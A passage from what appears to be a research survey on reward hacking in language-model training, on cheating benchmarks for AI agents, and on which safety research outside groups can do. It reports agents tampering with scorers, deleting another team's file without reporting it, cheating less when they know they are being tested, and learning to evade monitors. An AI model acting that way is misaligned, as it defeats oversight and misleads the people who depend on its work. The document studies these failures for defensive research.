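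The largest policy in the comparisons across sizes had 32 billion parameters. Larger models can learn to cheat, as Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments with Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b showed, but those experiments weren't designed to measure how the amount of cheating changes with size.

### Mechanisms, rankings and numbers

Small studies are most useful for identifying mechanisms. Policies have learned to pad their output when trained on human preferences, medical rubrics and the sufficiency verifier, in each case because the reward didn't adequately penalize padding. A larger policy would probably respond to the same incentive. Starvation results from subtracting a group's average score, so it should occur at any model size under an algorithm that does this. Small studies can't show which mechanism will dominate at the frontier, or rule out others that occur only in more capable policies.

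Rankings are less reliable, and rankings of training algorithms look more fragile than rankings of rewards or verifiers. Yao and colleagues found that a reward that also checked the answer did better than the one that favoured refusals at all four model sizes, and Arunkumar and colleagues' broad ordering of verifiers held when the software changed. Yao and colleagues also compared GRPO with its variant DAPO, using an extreme reward for one exact refusal phrase. At 2 billion parameters, DAPO produced hacking in 67.2% of responses, far more than GRPO. At 8 billion, its rate was 45.5%, slightly below GRPO's. A developer who relied on the smaller test would have rejected DAPO for a disadvantage that had disappeared by 8 billion parameters.

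Numerical results should not be carried over from one set-up to another. These include the scaling-law coefficients, the divergence at which gold reward peaks, the step at which hacking begins and the size of the damage. A formula can still be useful if a laboratory refits it to its own models and rewards. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula extrapolated well, but within a single set-up.

### A direct test of transfer

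Researchers could test transfer by using small models to predict the results of larger ones before training them. The tasks would be long, multi-step ones that a program can score exactly, and the models could come in perhaps four sizes from one family, ranging from a few billion parameters to several hundred billion. At each size, researchers would train policies against the exact program and against five flawed rewards, such as incomplete tests, a rubric grader and a preference reward model. Before training the largest models, they would publish predictions of the direction and size of each flawed reward's effect on the exact score, and of how the five rank by the damage they cause. Five rewards make the test reasonably demanding, because a random guess would have only a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them correctly, compared with 1 in 6 for three rewards.

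The researchers should use one set of tasks that is the same for every model and another chosen separately for each model. The second set would contain tasks the model initially solves about 20% of the time, so larger models would get harder ones. If hacking declined with model size only on the shared set, that would probably be because larger models found those tasks easier.

A learned gold reward should score the same responses without influencing the training. Comparing its scores with the exact program's would show how much of the real damage a conventional study would have detected. If that share stayed close to 100% as the policies grew, researchers could trust cheaper studies with synthetic gold rewards. If the share fell, those studies would be most misleading about frontier models.

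With three random seeds, the full design takes 36 runs at each model size. At the largest size, the researchers could keep all six rewards but use one set of tasks and two seeds, which would take 12 runs. Before starting the large runs, they should repeat the smallest ones in a second codebase. If the amount of damage changes as much as it did for Arunkumar and colleagues, they should predict only its direction and order for the larger models.

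## Which work outside researchers are best placed to do

An important problem can still be a poor choice for a university group. A laboratory that is losing money on the problem may solve it first, or the work may need checkpoints and reward signals that outsiders can't see. AI agents can also now do some alignment research for a few dollars an hour, which changes which work is the best use of a person's time.

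### Visible cheating

Customers don't want an agent that fakes its results, so developers have a commercial reason to stop agents from cheating in ways people notice. The widest public comparison of their success is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so developers can't train on them.

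*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with scenarios in 11 environments, where agents attempt each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

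| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scores for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most.

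The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to attribute to the choice of scenarios. At least two companies have found ways to make cheating rare in tests like these. But the table compares different models at one time, so it can't show how fast any company is improving. The averages also don't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2, but a model that cheated occasionally in every scenario could get the same score. The first model would need a fix for that one scenario, while the second would need a change in its general disposition.

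An earlier test was less encouraging. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had examined for cheating had cheated. The models sometimes broke the rules while searching for hidden "flags" in cybersecurity exercises. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rate over 475 runs was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, differences this small could easily be chance, so these three generations show no clear improvement. Comparing these rates with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% wouldn't show a sudden improvement either, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

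A low score may also mean that a model behaves well when it detects signs of a test. In a test from November 2026, Fable 5.2 cheated on one task 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when told that it was in a benchmark. If Gray Swan's scenarios had the same effect as this notice, a measured rate of 4.1% would correspond to about 20% elsewhere. But the ratio comes from one model on one task, and there is no evidence that it carries over. The notice may also have reduced cheating by making it clearer that a shortcut would defeat the purpose of the exercise. And 34% isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use, because the model may have detected signs of a test without being told.

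The tracker can rank models on a shared set of tasks, and the notice experiment can show that beliefs about testing change behaviour. Neither can show how often a model cheats when it is sure nobody is checking. An outside researcher with ordinary paid access to the models could combine the two designs by running many scenarios with and without the notice, plus a version that forbids shortcuts without mentioning a benchmark. If the prohibition alone reduced cheating as much as the notice did, awareness of testing would be a less likely explanation for the notice's effect.

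Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, the models may have misunderstood the rules.

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* asks whether the drop in visible misbehaviour means that models are becoming aligned or only more reward-seeking. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues make the second possibility hard to dismiss. A laboratory will usually repair an exploit it can see, but it has less reason to publish evidence that its model's low cheating rate depends on the model's beliefs about the grader. Outside researchers can look for that evidence and compare companies using the same test.

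Researchers outside the leading laboratories can still do useful work on reducing visible cheating. Open-weight models did badly on Gray Swan's test, and they are the models university groups can retrain.

### Research that agents can already do

Anthropic's automated researchers are another reason to be cautious about choosing a project aimed only at improving a known score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared the result with the others before trying again.

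For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum score of 1 has closed half of the gap to the maximum. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks for the same failure. If a method closed 50%, 50% and 2%, the ordinary average would be 34% but the geometric mean only 17%, so the agents couldn't do well while neglecting one benchmark. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general capability.

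For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

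The comparison favored the agents, who could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the people submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining what the agents find.

The costs make that division attractive even if the agents' ideas are no better. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. The study paid each researcher $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

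The agents' work depended heavily on the quality of the measurements. When they optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. This is a form of overoptimization, with the research benchmark as the proxy and the agent as the policy. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

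The study also leaves out much of what makes reward hacking difficult. It targeted reward hacking in a 2-billion-parameter model with ready-made tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where a frontier model would learn to hack. Failures that appear only after days of agentic work would be much slower to study, and the agents would have nothing to optimize if a failure had no benchmark.

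### Judging which problems matter

Agents do less well when nobody can score their work immediately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident after discussing their disagreements. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

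With 92 pairs, a score from random guessing would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Greater general ability hasn't brought the models closer to these researchers' judgement. But TASTE measures agreement with the researchers, not whether the proposals they preferred led to better research, and experienced researchers can share the same mistaken preferences.

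As a partial check, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with work that people published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature available in 2025. They chose similar topics but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that people later pursued. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so the models probably had not found opportunities that people had missed.

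Feedback could explain why this differs from the results of Chen and colleagues, whose agents were good at concrete approaches. Those agents tested a method, saw its score and tried again, whereas the models in *IdeaTaste* had to predict what would work. *TasteVal* (2026) also weakens any claim that research judgement is beyond current models, because Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded the paper's expert baseline at designing experiments on a fixed problem.

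The safest conclusion is that a good measure makes much of the remaining work easier to automate. A group that spends two years lowering a 2-billion-parameter model's score on an existing reward-hacking benchmark is competing with agents that can try about 150 methods in a weekend. It could instead find a reliable way to measure a failure that nobody measures yet, which would give those agents and the laboratories something to work on. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for the same strategy of building more safety tasks with easily checked scores, delegating them to AI, and leaving people to decide which scores are worth improving and why.

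Agents could exploit a bad measure as efficiently as they improve on a good one. A useful contribution would therefore include several independent tests of the same behaviour, with at least one kept hidden, and evidence that the scores track something people care about, such as whether maintainers would accept the code. Gathering that evidence takes longer than writing a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues' system helps least with this part.

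Measurement won't stay a human task indefinitely. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation. If it worked, people would still have to recognize the failure and check that the evaluation captured it.

### Access to the training run

Answering some of the most important questions requires information from inside a laboratory. To learn how a particular reward changed a model, for instance, a researcher needs checkpoints from before and after training on that reward.

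A few organizations now have closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

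Apollo has also called for third-party "training-run assessments", which it says involve checkpoints, reinforcement learning environments and reward signals, among other topics. Such assessments would suit the study of overoptimization better than examining the finished model. An assessor who could see the reward for each training response could compare it with an independent judgement of the same response and see when the two began to diverge. The assessor could also check what laboratories disclose about their mix of rewards.

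This kind of access will probably remain scarce, since each assessor sees trade secrets and takes up employees' time. A doctoral student shouldn't plan a thesis around it. Outside groups would do better to develop a method on open models, which embedded assessors can then apply where the data are confidential. Checks like the one Højmark and colleagues ran on models trained to please a known party don't require a frontier model.

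Open environments make this preparation easier. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable exploits to a widely used set of command-line and coding tasks, so a program can recognize the cheating without a human reader or a language-model judge. Efroni tested whether instructions could prevent cheating, including exploits that the instructions didn't cover, and released all the environments and the agents' records. Other researchers can use those records to test a new detector without paying to run the agents again.

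Planted exploits provide a known answer for testing detectors, which real environments lack. However, a detector that catches them may miss stranger exploits that a model finds on its own. Audits of real verifiers are a useful complement, and outside researchers can do them using published training data.

### A small experiment on a current problem

A university group can isolate one decision that laboratories face and test it cheaply, even though it can't reproduce a frontier training run. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the use of monitors in training. A monitor flags responses that appear to cheat. Penalizing those responses, the obvious next step, can teach a policy to cheat in ways that the monitor misses.

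GRPO's group averages help explain why. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a coding task: two honest solutions, three exploits that the monitor detects, one exploit that it misses, and two failures. Without a penalty, six attempts earn a reward of 1, and the undetected exploit has an advantage of +0.58. If a penalty reduces the detected exploits' reward to zero, only three attempts earn 1, and the undetected exploit's advantage rises to +1.29. The honest solutions get the same increase, so whether training favors them or undetected exploits depends on which are easier for the policy to produce.

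The alternative, called GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and changes which parameters learn from each response. Ward and colleagues add two sets of new neurons to a frozen model. Responses that the monitor flags update only the "forget" set, while the others update both. After training, the researchers delete the forget set, hoping to remove the model's tendency to cheat. During training, they also train the model without the forget set on separate tasks that can't be hacked, so that it still works after the deletion.

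In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return the test along with the answer. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor recognized only the first trick. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped using that trick but removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts, so someone relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

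With GRAFT, the policy used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, measured on a version that couldn't be hacked. When both sets learned from every response, deleting one of them left cheating at about 22%, so separating the updates mattered.

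Ward and colleagues tested the method in a setting that favoured it, choosing environments where penalties were known to fail. They don't estimate how often that happens in practice. Their monitors used simple rules, whereas a laboratory would probably use a language model. The reinforcement learning experiments used single responses and models of at most 8 billion parameters. In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, GRAFT reduced cheating more than the alternatives did, but it often lowered performance somewhat on the intended task. It can also fail if the undetected exploits have too little in common with the detected ones.

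In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on other agents' coding work, half of which contained cheating. When a prompt then urged the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it cheated on none of them, while the model before training cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, the benefit was unclear because the cheating rate was already below about 5% with most methods. Each method had only one training run.

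This gives a laboratory a specific comparison to run and a reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't establish that the laboratory should adopt GRAFT. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also describes public code to start from. Outside researchers could first replace the simple monitor with a language model and extend the tasks to several steps. If the advantage disappeared, they would have saved the laboratory an expensive experiment.

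### Programmes and agendas

Training programmes and fellowships also give people who don't work at a laboratory a practical route into this research. GRAFT came from MATS, a research training programme that also funded it, and had advisers at Anthropic and the research organization FAR AI. The automated-researcher and TASTE studies came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Such programmes can provide computing power and advice about which problems are current, although a laboratory's advisers may also steer fellows toward questions the laboratory already finds interesting.

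Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, sets out a research agenda on why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures, which the researchers tested on several training pipelines.

Predicting which habits will spread is close to what Li and colleagues and Moya and colleagues tried to do for exploits, and it suits outsiders for much the same reason. They can test a theory, and perhaps refute it, on a small open model before anyone asks for access to a large one. Researchers could publish a prediction for a model with public checkpoints, train it and count the habits, then ask an embedded assessor to repeat the count on a confidential run. The assessor would need to release only whether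 each habit became more or less common, which a laboratory could approve much more easily than releasing its environments or rewards.
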